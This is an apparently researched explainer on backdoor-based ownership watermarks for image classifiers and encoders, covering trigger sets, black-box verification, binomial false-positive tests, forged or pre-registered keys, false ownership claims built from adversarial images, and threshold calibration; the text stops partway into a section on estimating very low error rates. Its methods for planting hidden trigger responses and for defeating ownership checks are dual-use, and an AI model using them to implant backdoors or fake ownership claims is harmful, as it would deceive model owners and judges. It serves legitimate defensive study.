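# Whether a backdoor-based model watermark can still be detected after fine-tuning, quantisation, JPEG compression and cropping

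## What a backdoor watermark is and how its owner checks for it

A backdoor-based watermark is a set of secret responses that the owner of a neural network trains into it to recognise copies later. The owner picks a few unusual inputs, chooses an answer for each, and trains the network to give those answers while behaving normally on all other inputs. A network trained independently would give the same answers only by chance, so if a competitor's product gives most of them, it is probably running a copy.

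A backdoor watermark is attractive because its owner can check for it by sending pictures to the suspected network and reading the answers, without opening the network itself. Someone who steals a trained model will seldom publish the file. In the IBM patent *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) expect the thief to put the model behind an online service that accepts a picture and returns only an answer.

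The trigger is the pattern, image or phrase that brings out the secret response. The trigger set is the collection of secret inputs, with their expected answers, that the owner keeps for checking, and trigger accuracy is the share of that set on which a model gives the expected answer. A marked model has the watermark trained in, while an unmarked model was trained independently without it. The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. The *T2S* watermarking paper (2026) notes that an owner can reuse images from training when checking for the watermark, while an attacker's trigger usually has to work on images the network has never seen.

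Two papers from 2018 established the method. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random class (one became an "automobile") and mixed them into the training data of ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 classes, the marked models gave the assigned class for all 100 pictures, while an unmarked model did so for 7. The mark barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images, which was 93.81% for a model trained from scratch with the mark and 93.42% for one without it. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, usually cited as Zhang et al., Molloy, Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger and checked for them remotely, through the suspected service. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural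 Networks* (2021) describes the two schemes as closely related, except that Adi and colleagues added cryptography to secure the owner's claim.

### Forty secret images

The owner of a classifier that sorts photographs into 10 classes might set aside 40 of its training images as triggers. These numbers follow an experiment in *ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022). The owner replaces each trigger's true label with one of the 10 classes drawn at random, so a photograph of a ship may be labelled a frog, and then trains the network as usual on all the images. With about 40,000 training images, the triggers make up one in a thousand.

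Embedding the watermark requires no change to the training procedure. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the answers fit the labels. A modern network has many more weights than the task needs, so it can memorise a few exceptions along with the general rule. Security researchers had mostly treated this spare capacity as a weakness, but watermarking uses it to store the owner's triggers. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) states that the marked model must agree with an unmarked one on nearly all ordinary inputs and must respond reliably to the triggers. Meeting the first requirement reduces accuracy only slightly. In Kallas and Furon's tests, accuracy fell by 0.05 of a percentage point on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 40 triggers, and by at most 0.66 points on CIFAR-10, even with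 larger trigger sets.

To check a suspected model, the owner sends the 40 images to its public interface, notes the label that comes back for each, and counts the matches. Writing $f$ for the suspected model, $x_i$ for a trigger image and $\tilde{y}_i$ for its secret label:

$$\text{trigger accuracy} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = \tilde{y}_i\right]$$

An accurate unmarked model classifies the ship correctly, so it matches the secret label only when the random draw happened to pick the true class. That happens in one case in 10, so the model should score about 4 out of 40. An unmarked model that is inaccurate or favours some classes does no better on average. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* that the owner drew the labels without reference to any model, so each match has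 a probability of 1 in 10 whatever the model predicts.

A marked model scores far higher, though not always 40. With 40 triggers, Kallas and Furon got 37 matches on CIFAR-10 and 33 on MNIST from unaltered marked models, so a copy with 33 matches may have lost nothing. The number of matches needed as proof depends on the false-positive rate, which is how often the owner is willing to flag an innocent model. Poursiami and colleagues, with 50 triggers and 10 classes, require 14 matches for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The patent by Gu and colleagues treats a single query as sufficient. With random labels that would be a poor test, since one unmarked model in 10 would pass it.

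Owners differ in how often they show the network the triggers during training. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch, the set of images processed in one training step (100 on CIFAR-10). They also compared training a watermarked model from scratch with adding the watermark to an already trained model. Both methods initially gave 100% trigger accuracy, but the watermarks were not equally durable under fine-tuning. Poursiami and colleagues instead repeated each trigger until the repeats made up about 1% of the training data.

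Their experiments also show that ordinary training plants a mark only if it can memorise exceptions. They tested hyperdimensional classifiers, which turn each input into a vector of 10,000 numbers and keep one prototype vector per class. Two versions that go over the data repeatedly and correct their mistakes learned nearly all of the 50 triggers (47.7 or more on average). The simplest version adds up the examples of each class in a single pass. It got only 3.0 to 7.7 triggers right, no better than chance, because the other examples in the sum outweigh the triggers.

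The owner must keep the trigger set secret and be able to prove that it existed first. Otherwise, anyone could find pictures that a finished model labels strangely and present those as a watermark. Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the triggers and labels before any dispute arises, which keeps them hidden but prevents the owner from changing them later. Kallas and Furon object that a usurper could alter pictures slightly until a stolen model gives the answers the usurper wants, and that nobody had tested the commitment scheme against this. In their scheme, the owner doesn't choose the labels. Instead, a hash function, a fixed procedure whose output nobody can steer, computes all 40 labels from the 40 images and a secret key. Changing one pixel in one image produces a new set of labels, and the work needed to forge a convincing set grows exponentially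 with the strength of the proof.

Even an honest owner takes a risk by revealing the trigger set, because outsiders can then train a copy of the model to give different outputs on it. The owner can avoid this by showing the set only to a trusted judge who keeps it private. If no such judge is available, Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets and revealing a different one each time, up to the number that the model can hold without losing accuracy.

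### Kinds of trigger

The most familiar alternative to relabelled photographs is a local patch, a visible mark in a fixed place. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the marked model classifies a photograph of a car as "airplane" when the word "TEST" is on it, and as "automobile" when the word is absent. *OVLA* (2023) describes a small yellow square, while the patch in *SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) covers 35% of the picture.

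A second kind of trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The IBM patent uses random noise. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) marks models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It computes a different faint overlay for each image, and every overlay carries the same secret message. *ComMark* (2025) makes its triggers by compressing ordinary images, and finds that even slight JPEG compression is enough for the network to learn the response. Ordinary JPEG files could set off such a trigger by accident, and *ComMark* measures resistance to false triggering as well as its success rate.

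A trigger can be a whole image unrelated to the model's task, with no added pattern. Examples include the abstract pictures used by Adi and colleagues and a handwritten "1" shown to a model that recognises food. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of house numbers as triggers for a classifier of animals and vehicles.

Finally, the owner can make triggers by altering training images or their labels. In the running example, only the label changes. Ngo and colleagues also tested triggers with an adversarial alteration, a small calculated change to the pixels that pushes a classifier towards a wrong answer. Kallas and Furon prefer unaltered photographs because they look like any other query. If a service can spot an odd-looking trigger, it can decline to answer it properly, and the check then fails even though the mark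 is still in the model.

For test design, the more important division is between a pattern and a fixed list of images. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a logo or noise pattern works on any image and leads to one label, whereas abstract images form a closed set with several labels. An owner with a logo can stamp it on a thousand fresh photographs and get a fine-grained measurement. An owner with 40 relabelled photographs has only 40 queries, so each lost trigger lowers trigger accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. But when every trigger shares one label, as with a logo, the 1-in-10 reasoning no longer holds, because an unmarked model that tends to label odd-looking pictures "airplane" could match many of them.

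### What the owner looks for in the answer

A classifier responds with a label, so the owner counts matches. An image encoder instead turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers that other programs use as input. Cong and colleagues therefore train the encoder together with a small decoder that the owner keeps. To check a suspected encoder, the owner feeds it images with the secret patch, passes the resulting vectors through the decoder, and compares each output with a secret vector of 256 numbers. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for nearly all random pairs with that many dimensions. An image counts as a match if its similarity is above 0.5, and the encoder counts as a copy if more than half of the images match. Unmarked encoders in their experiments produced no matches. *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive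 Learning* (2022) trains the encoder to give patched images vectors as different as possible from a normal encoder's, which is expected to make any classifier built on top label those images differently.

*Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that also covers image models, describes schemes for image generators in which the trigger is words in the prompt or pixels in an input image, and the owner's mark appears at a set place in the picture the model returns. The owner has to find the mark in that picture, so any change to the picture before it reaches the owner can make the check fail.

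Two other kinds of watermark are easily confused with a backdoor watermark. One is written into the model's weights, like the bit string that *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) embeds in the parameters of one or more layers. Only someone who has the model's file can read it. The other is placed in generated content, like the mark that *AngelFingerprint* (2026) leaves in edited images. It appears in the model's ordinary outputs and is used to trace those images, without a secret query.

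### Where each kind of processing acts

After the owner plants the watermark and before they check for it, fine-tuning or quantisation may change a copy of the model, and JPEG compression or cropping may change the images that go into or come out of it.

| Processing | What it alters | What happens in the 40-image check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning (further training on data without triggers) | The model's weights | Intact images reach a model that has since learned from other data |
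| Low-bit quantisation (storing the model in fewer bits) | The weights, sometimes also the intermediate values | Intact images reach a coarser version of the model |
| JPEG compression | The query image or, with a generator, the output | Images that have lost fine detail reach an intact model |
| Cropping | The query image or, with a generator, the output | Images that have lost their edges reach an intact model |

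*DeepTracer* (2025) warns that some papers use "quantisation" to mean coarsening the input image, which belongs in the lower half of the table. JPEG compression can happen even after the owner has sent a perfect file, if the service compresses every upload before passing it to the model. Kallas and Furon simulate this by compressing and decompressing each image just before it enters the network.

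A failed check can therefore have more than one cause. If cropping removed the corner with the logo, the model never received the trigger, so the failure is not evidence that the watermark is gone, and a better query may still produce the response. If fine-tuning has overwritten the response, a cleaner image will not help. The owner sees the same low count in both cases and usually cannot tell what the service did to the model or the image.

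All of this processing can happen without bad intent. Ngo and colleagues describe licensed customers who fine-tune a model on their own data to suit their business. Quantisation makes models smaller and faster, and Kallas and Furon report that one common form cuts the size to a quarter and speeds up answers two to three times. *AngelFingerprint* notes that cropping and compression are among the most common things that happen to images shared online. A thief who wants a cheap, fast service will do much the same as an honest customer, perhaps without knowing that the model has a watermark. A useful test therefore has to show whether the watermark survives innocent processing as well as theft.

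## Deciding what counts as a false positive

Researchers use "false positive" for three different events. The first is when an ordinary image triggers the watermark response in a marked model. The second is when an unmarked model passes the owner's check, so the owner accuses an innocent company of running a copy. The third is when a model appears to match a key that someone made up after seeing the finished model. A key is the secret part of the check, either the trigger images and their labels or the secret number from which the owner generates them.

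A low rate for one of these events doesn't imply a low rate for the others. The watermark test in *BadCLIP++* (2026) concerns the first. It uses a model that turns images into vectors, and flags an image if its vector is close to the average vector of the triggers. The main measure is the share of trigger images flagged when the threshold is set to flag at most 1 in 10,000 clean images. A good result means that the marked model rarely places customers' ordinary pictures near the triggers, but it doesn't show how an unmarked model would respond to the triggers.

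A model without the watermark can also pass the check. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a simplified variant of its robot watermark that trained only a final classifier layer for the check. An official model without the watermark scored 98% on it, so the check could not distinguish that model from the protected one. With the finished design, unmarked models scored below 0.3%.

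In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of the third. They mark spiking neural networks, whose neurons build up a charge and fire when it crosses a threshold, and they read the watermark from the charge inside selected neurons. Unlike a backdoor check, this requires access to the model file, but the statistics are much the same. They tried 30,000 random keys on 20 marked models and one unmarked model, and no key passed. On a smaller unmarked network, a random key matched 13 of 32 bits, but a key they chose after inspecting the network matched all 32.

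Papers often report another number in place of the false-positive rate. *DeepTracer* uses the trigger accuracy of unmarked models as its sign of false positives. But trigger accuracy is a share of triggers, so its average doesn't show what share of unmarked models would be wrongly flagged. An average of 10% could mean that all unmarked models score close to 10% and the owner never accuses anyone wrongly. It could also mean that one model in ten scores 100% and the rest score zero.

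### The binomial test

When the labels are random, the owner can calculate the chance of a false accusation without training a single unmarked model. Kallas and Furon do this with a binomial test. With $s$ triggers and $c$ classes, each label matches the answer of an unrelated model with probability $1/c$, so the number of chance matches $M$ follows the distribution Binomial$(s, 1/c)$. The p-value is the probability that chance alone gives at least the $m$ matches that the owner observed:

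$$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{s} \binom{s}{j}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{s-j}$$

These probabilities soon become too small to read comfortably, so they convert them into bits and call the result rarity:

$$R = -\log_2 P(M \ge m)$$

Each further bit halves the probability. Ten bits is about 1 in 1,000, and 20 bits about 1 in a million. For the owner with 40 triggers and 10 classes, the formula gives:

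| Matches out of 40 | Trigger accuracy | Probability by chance | Rarity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 30% | 0.00038 | 11.4 |
| 13 | 32.5% | 0.00009 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 40% | 0.0000006 | 20.7 |
| 33 | 82.5% | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 86.5 |

Detection at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 13 matches. Even a trigger accuracy of 33% counts as detection. A marked model that starts with 33 matches can lose 20 of them and still be detected. Kallas and Furon suggest a stricter rule of 20 bits, which requires 16 matches.

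The number of matches needed to detect a watermark depends on the number of classes as well as the number of triggers. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 with 50 triggers, Poursiami and colleagues require 18 matches for a task with 6 classes but only 8 for one with 26. The same trigger accuracy can therefore be strong evidence of a watermark in one model and weak evidence in another, which is a good reason to report the p-value alongside the accuracy.

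Kallas and Furon also give a simpler upper bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, for planning how many triggers to plant. If $r$ is the trigger accuracy that the owner expects to find, then

$$s \gtrsim \frac{R \ln 2}{2(r - 1/c)^2}$$

An owner who expects half the triggers to survive processing, and wants a false-positive probability of at most 2⁻²⁰ (20 bits), would need 44 triggers by this formula but only 24 by the exact sum. The bound never understates the false-positive probability, but it can greatly overstate it. For 13 matches in 40 triggers it gives 0.017, nearly 200 times the true value, so it is a poor way to decide whether a borderline copy has kept its watermark.

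The binomial test is valid even if an unmarked model classifies all 40 triggers as "airplane", because the owner drew each trigger's label separately. Similarity between the trigger images therefore doesn't invalidate the test.

Poursiami and colleagues checked this with 36,000 trials on each of four datasets. They queried unmarked models, and marked models using keys unrelated to the models' own watermarks. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, between 0.014% and 0.067% of the trials passed, compared with theoretical rates of 0.029% to 0.077%. The theoretical rates are below 0.1% because the number of matches is always a whole number, so no threshold gives exactly 0.1%.

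Small changes in how the owner draws the labels can make the calculation wrong. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey and comparison of image watermarks, describes the labels used by Adi and colleagues as random draws that exclude the image's true class. With 10 classes, that leaves nine possible labels. An accurate unmarked model will then match less often than before, but one that gets the triggers wrong can match with probability 1 in 9. In that worst case, 13 matches have a probability of 0.00026, so the owner needs 14.

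The p-value is the chance of drawing an unlucky key, but an owner usually draws one key and then checks many models with it. Unmarked models trained on similar data give similar answers, so a key that happens to fit one of them will probably fit others. Riaño and colleagues allow for this by counting keys rather than key-model pairs. Their 30,000 keys and 21 models make about 630,000 pairs, but they counted a key as a failure if it gave a false positive on even one model. Counting pairs could have made bad keys look up to 21 times rarer than they were.

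### Triggers that share one label

If every trigger uses a logo or noise pattern that should produce "airplane", the owner makes one random draw instead of 40, and the binomial formula no longer applies. If an unmarked model puts all noisy pictures in a single class, it matches either all 40 triggers or none. The chance that the owner picked that class, and so gets 40 out of 40, is 1 in 10, whereas the binomial formula would give 1 in 10⁴⁰.

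Lukas and colleagues drew 100 random keys of 100 triggers each for every scheme and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models. They then modelled the scores and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it by chance 5% of the time. For random labels, the threshold was 15.0% trigger accuracy. The binomial distribution has a mean of 10 matches in 100 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a threshold of 14.9%, close to the measured one.

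For noise triggers with a single target class, the threshold was 48.7%. An owner who applied the binomial test to 49 matches in 100 would report a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²³, even though an innocent model reaches that score about 5% of the time.

A shared label doesn't always raise the threshold. When the trigger was a white square in the corner of a photograph, the threshold was only 7.2%, lower than for random labels. The square covers a small part of the picture, so an unmarked model presumably still recognises the subject. The thresholds also change with the task. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the threshold was 2.3% for noise triggers and 0.7% for random labels. An owner can't reliably guess which single-label triggers will cause false positives in unmarked models, and has to measure it.

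The measurement needs several varied, unmarked models. For ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues used 20 publicly available models with different architectures. The panel should also include models trained on data much like the owner's, since these are the most likely to be wrongly accused. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how an innocent model trained on similar data could score as high as 90% under dataset inference, a method that looks for traces of the owner's training data and uses no planted triggers. The robot model that scored 98% also shows the need for varied models, because the fault came to light on an alternative clean model. A panel of 20 or 30 models can expose a bad trigger set, but it is far too small to demonstrate a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

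Control queries would be a useful addition to the panel. *CBW* (2025) marks speech datasets so that their owner can recognise voice-recognition systems trained on them. Even a system that never saw the data will sometimes accept a stranger's voice, so one successful trigger doesn't prove that the system was trained on it. The owner therefore plays both the trigger sounds and ordinary strangers' voices to the same system, and claims ownership only if the difference in acceptance is statistically significant. For an image classifier, the owner could send each photograph twice, once with the secret noise and once with fresh noise of the same strength. If the model labels noisy pictures "airplane" whatever the noise, it will give both versions that label.

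### From images to models

A single query to an image encoder or generator can be strong evidence, because the output is a long vector or a hidden message rather than one of ten labels. Researchers tend to report a false-positive rate per image in these cases, but the owner needs a rate per model and has to choose how many images must test positive to justify an accusation.

Suppose the owner sends 100 query images, and each has a probability of 1 in 10,000 of producing a false hit on an unmarked model. If the owner accuses on a single hit, the chance of a false accusation is

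$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100} \approx 0.01,$$

or 1 in 100, which is 100 times worse than the quoted rate. If the owner requires two hits, it falls to

$$P(\text{two or more}) \approx \binom{100}{2} \times 0.0001^2 \approx 0.00005.$$

So requiring two hits out of 100 queries keeps the false positive rate per model below 1 in 10,000, provided that the queries are independent. The per-query rate used in this calculation must be the rate at which unmarked models produce a hit on the trigger images, not the rate at which clean images set off the marked model.

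In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) set one threshold for each image and another for the whole model. They plant a 32-bit message in a vision model's response to each trigger image and count the image as a hit if at most 5 bits are wrong. If an unmarked model got each bit right half the time, this would happen for about 1 image in 18,000. They then put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that an unmarked model produces more than 600 hits. To calculate this bound, they estimate the matching probabilities from 1,000 unmarked models and multiply them across images, which assumes that the images are independent.

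That assumption can fail in at least two ways. First, the images may repeat. If the 100 queries are 50 photographs, each sent in two nearly identical versions, a false hit on one version will usually bring a hit on the other. The chance of two or more hits is then about 50 × 0.0001, or 0.005, which is 100 times the calculated value. The owner can avoid this by counting each source photograph once.

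Differences between models are harder to deal with. An image-level rate is an average, which can hide one bad model. If 99 out of 100 unmarked models never produce a false hit and the last one produces a false hit on 1% of images, the average is exactly 1 in 10,000. But the last model gets two or more hits on 100 images about 26% of the time, so the false positive rate across all models is 0.0026, about 50 times what the average would predict. Sending more images makes this worse, because the bad model is then almost certain to be wrongly identified as watermarked.

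The solution is to run the complete check on each unmarked model and count how many pass, because a million clean responses from one model are still evidence about only one model. A cut-off far above two hits also gives some protection, since only a strong common cause could produce hundreds of false hits at once. Chistyakova and Pautov use a cut-off of 600, which leaves a wide margin.

### Keys made up afterwards

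All these calculations assume that the key existed before the model, or at least that nobody fitted it to the model. Kallas and Furon want the judge to suspect every claimant of fitting the key to a finished model, and they measure how much work a usurper would need to do this.

With a false-positive rate of $p$, a usurper who tries keys at random needs about $1/p$ of them to find one that passes. For the rule of 13 matches in 40, that is roughly 11,300 keys, which a computer can easily try. A usurper who can choose the images and labels freely doesn't need to search. The scheme of Kallas and Furon sets the labels with a hash, so the usurper is limited to trial and error, and the work grows in proportion to $2^R$.

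Ruling out forgery takes more matches than ruling out coincidence. By their formula, a forger needs about 450,000 hash computations at 13 matches and tens of millions at their own limit of 20 bits, which is still a modest job for an ordinary computer. At 33 matches the forger needs more than 10²⁷, which nobody can do. A fresh watermark with 33 matches is therefore enough to show that the key isn't forged. If processing has worn the watermark down to 13 matches, they still rule out coincidence at 1 in 10,000 but not forgery, so the owner depends much more on proving when the key was made.

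The owner can prove this with a commitment published before the model's release. Poursiami and colleagues suggest placing a hash of the key on a public ledger or with a trusted authority, which records the date. Riaño and colleagues include more in the hash: the key, the owner's identity, the release, and a fingerprint of the exact model file. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitment, and the judge confirms that it predates the suspected model and that the same key produces the matches. The fitted key that matched 32 bits out of 32 would fail this check.

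Dates alone don't stop someone from registering a great many keys and waiting for one to fit, as Riaño and colleagues mention. With 10,000 registered keys and the 13-match rule, the chance that at least one fits a given innocent model is about 59%. A judge can correct for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of keys the claimant has registered. After this correction, a claim with 33 matches would still be strong, but one with 13 would fail. The judge can make the correction only if they can find out how many keys there are.

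### False claims registered in advance

A commitment proves that the key is old, but not that the claimant made it honestly. Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest claimant can register a trigger set before the victim's model exists and still win an ownership claim over that model. The trigger set consists of altered images that many independently trained models misclassify in the same way, a known weakness of image classifiers, so the claimant doesn't need to embed a watermark.

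False ownership claims were tested against six ownership schemes, including that of Adi and colleagues, with 100 triggers each. The threshold for judging a model stolen was midway between the scores of unmarked models and those of stolen copies. For the Adi scheme on CIFAR-10, this threshold was 29%, but an innocent model with a different architecture and different training data scored 94.3%. The false claims passed thresholds set this way for all six schemes on every dataset. They also passed against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, where the innocent model scored 68.4% against a threshold of 42.4%.

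Under the binomial test, 94 matches in 100 would be overwhelming proof, but the test fails here because the claimant didn't draw the labels at random. The matches are real, but they come from a flaw the models share. Deriving the labels from a secret key helps only if the claimant can't adjust the images to suit them. One of the six schemes derived each label from its own image, using a method unaffected by small changes to the image, and the false claims still succeeded. Kallas and Furon's joint hash, which covers all the images at once, should make prepared images of little use at high rarity, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

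They propose several defences, all with drawbacks. The judge could choose the trigger set and give it to the owner before training, which removes the opportunity to cheat, but the judge would have to take part in every release, including the great majority that are never disputed. An honest model maker could train the model to resist altered images. This cut the false score on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the 29% threshold, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

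The most practical defence is again the panel, in which the judge trains several independent models, runs the claimant's triggers on them, and throws out the claim if they all appear to be stolen. This catches the prepared images because they work on nearly everybody's model. A persistent claimant might learn to craft triggers that spare the judge's panel, so Liu and colleagues would limit the number of disputes that one party can bring or make each one expensive. The panel also depends on timestamps. Without them, a claimant can tailor the triggers to the disputed model, and the panel won't reveal it. As far as Liu and colleagues knew in 2023, no existing model had a timestamp.

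Later papers address this threat. *SWAP* (2025), which protects the learned prompts that adapt image-and-text models to a task, lists two attacks it must withstand, one of which is a watermark registered in advance that can transfer between models. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the threat for fingerprints, which identify a model by its natural behaviour without any planted response. Older fingerprinting methods check only whether two models give similar outputs, and almost any pair of models does so on very easy images. *FIT-Print* instead requires the outputs to produce a particular signature set beforehand. In its tests, this blocked every false claim and flagged no independent model. The tests did not cover backdoor watermarks, but random labels serve much the same purpose there, as long as the claimant had no influence over them.

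## Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate

An image encoder returns a vector instead of a label, so its owner can't count matches and needs another measure of how strong a response is. A common choice is to store a watermark vector, such as the average of the vectors that the marked encoder gives to trigger images, and to score each new image by its cosine similarity to it. If $v(x)$ is the encoder's vector for image $x$ and $w$ is the stored vector, the score is

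$$s(x) = \frac{v(x)\cdot w}{\|v(x)\|\,\|w\|}$$

The owner flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The average of some trigger vectors isn't random the way secret labels are, so the owner can't calculate the false-positive rate (FPR) and has to estimate it by measuring how high clean images score.

To set a threshold $\tau$ with a very low false-positive rate (FPR), the owner scores a calibration set of clean images and chooses $\tau$ so that almost none of them score above it. The owner then keeps $\tau$ fixed and measures the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of trigger images that score above it. These trigger images must be new, because those used to compute the stored vector tend to lie close to it. The owner also uses a second set of clean images to check whether the FPR is what they intended.

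Small studies already follow this routine. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) sets its thresholds on 200 unmarked cases, checks them on 800 others, and reports both the intended and the measured FPR. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) sets thresholds for a 1% FPR on 100 clean images and re-tests them on 500 new ones, where some rates differ from 1%. One of its thresholds is 147 matching bits out of 256. The theoretical FPR is 1.03% if a score of exactly 147 counts as a detection and about 0.7% if it doesn't, so a report should state how scores equal to the threshold are counted.

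### How many clean images are enough

Suppose that none of $n$ independent clean images sets off the test. If the true FPR were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence, the owner needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

If there are zero events in $n$ trials, the rate is below approximately $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) requires 3,688 sources for a rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 under the $3/n$ rule. The higher number matches a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With the same interval,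 a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 36,900 images.

As with query images, each source photograph counts only once, so 30 crops from each of 1,000 photographs are much closer to 1,000 pieces of evidence than to 30,000.

The calculation also works when the owner uses the images to choose the threshold, provided the threshold is the highest score among them. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, proved a general version. If the owner sorts $n$ clean scores from lowest to highest and uses the $k$-th as the threshold, then

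$$P(\text{true FPR} > \alpha) \le \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}$$

Setting the threshold at the second-highest score with the same 95% confidence takes about 47,400 images, and the third-highest takes about 63,000. The extra images are worth having because a threshold that doesn't depend on a single extreme score is usually lower and so detects more triggers.

With 10,000 clean images, one or two extreme scores determine the threshold. If the owner sets the threshold so that exactly one image scores above it, the measured FPR is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 74% chance that the true rate is higher. Raising the threshold to the highest score reduces that chance to 37%. Tong and colleagues found the same problem at a much easier target. They simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that the measured FPR was at most 5%, but the true rate was above 5% in about half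 of them.

*Watermarking* (2026) reports simulations with 60 different calibration sets of 500 examples and a target false-positive rate of 1%. The average rate was close to the target, but the standard deviation between sets was 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. An owner normally has only one calibration set and could easily end up with a rate of 0.5% or 1.5%. With a 1% target, about five of the 500 scores lie above the threshold. A target of 1 in 10,000 would need about 50,000 images to leave five scores above the threshold and give the same relative precision.

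Some papers instead promise the correct rate on average over calibration sets, which takes fewer images. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, describe the standard method, which gives an image the p-value

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

With $n$ calibration images, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, so reaching 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 images. That number guarantees the false-positive rate only on average over possible calibration sets. The figure of 29,956 is the number needed for the guarantee to apply to the owner's particular set.

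If all 30 unmarked models in a panel fail the owner's check, the same calculation gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5% on the share of unmarked models that would pass.

### The uncertainty in the true-positive rate

If a test detects 820 of 1,000 trigger images, the TPR is 82%, with a 95% interval of roughly

$$0.82 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}} = 0.82 \pm 0.024$$

A fall from 82% to 80% after quantisation could be chance if the owner used different triggers for the two measurements. With only 100 triggers, the margin of error would be 7.5 percentage points. Using the same images before and after quantisation makes small changes easier to detect.

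This interval leaves out error in the threshold, which can be the larger source of uncertainty. Suppose that clean scores and trigger scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that a threshold with a true FPR of exactly 1 in 10,000 would detect 82% of triggers. If an owner sets the threshold at the highest of 10,000 clean scores, there is a 95% chance that its true FPR is between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 2,700, which corresponds to a TPR between 53% and 90%. With the tenth-highest of 100,000 clean scores, the TPR range is 77% to 85%. A paper that tests 1,000 triggers against a threshold from 10,000 clean images might report 82% plus or minus 2.4 points when the uncertainty is many times larger.

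The interval also applies to one marked model, and can't show how much the result would change if the owner trained the watermark again.

### How averages hide failure

Many papers summarise a detector by its accuracy or by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) at every threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The part of the curve below an FPR of 1 in 10,000 takes up a ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a test that detects nothing there can still have an AUC of 0.9999.

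The clearest measurements of this problem come from membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model saw a particular example in training. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, guessing that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it was low. On equal numbers of training examples and others, the attack was right 60% of the time, but at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most certain, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from images with high error, since all of the 1% with the highest error were outside the training data.

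They also give a hypothetical example in the other direction. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can support an accusation against anyone. The first attack's AUC is about 0.51, lower than that of the simple attack that failed. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on CIFAR-10 have AUCs of about 0.81, but one fails at low FPR.

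An owner who wants to accuse a company has the same priorities. A missed trigger matters little if there are more to try, but a false alarm could lead to a false accusation. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR and the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a partial AUC, which covers only the low-FPR part of the curve. It averages over several thresholds, so it is steadier than a single point, but it still needs enough clean cases to measure that part of the curve.

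### Counting, fitting the tail and drawing random keys

Counting false alarms requires the fewest assumptions, but showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million clean images without a false alarm. Researchers have two main options for quoting such a rate from less data.

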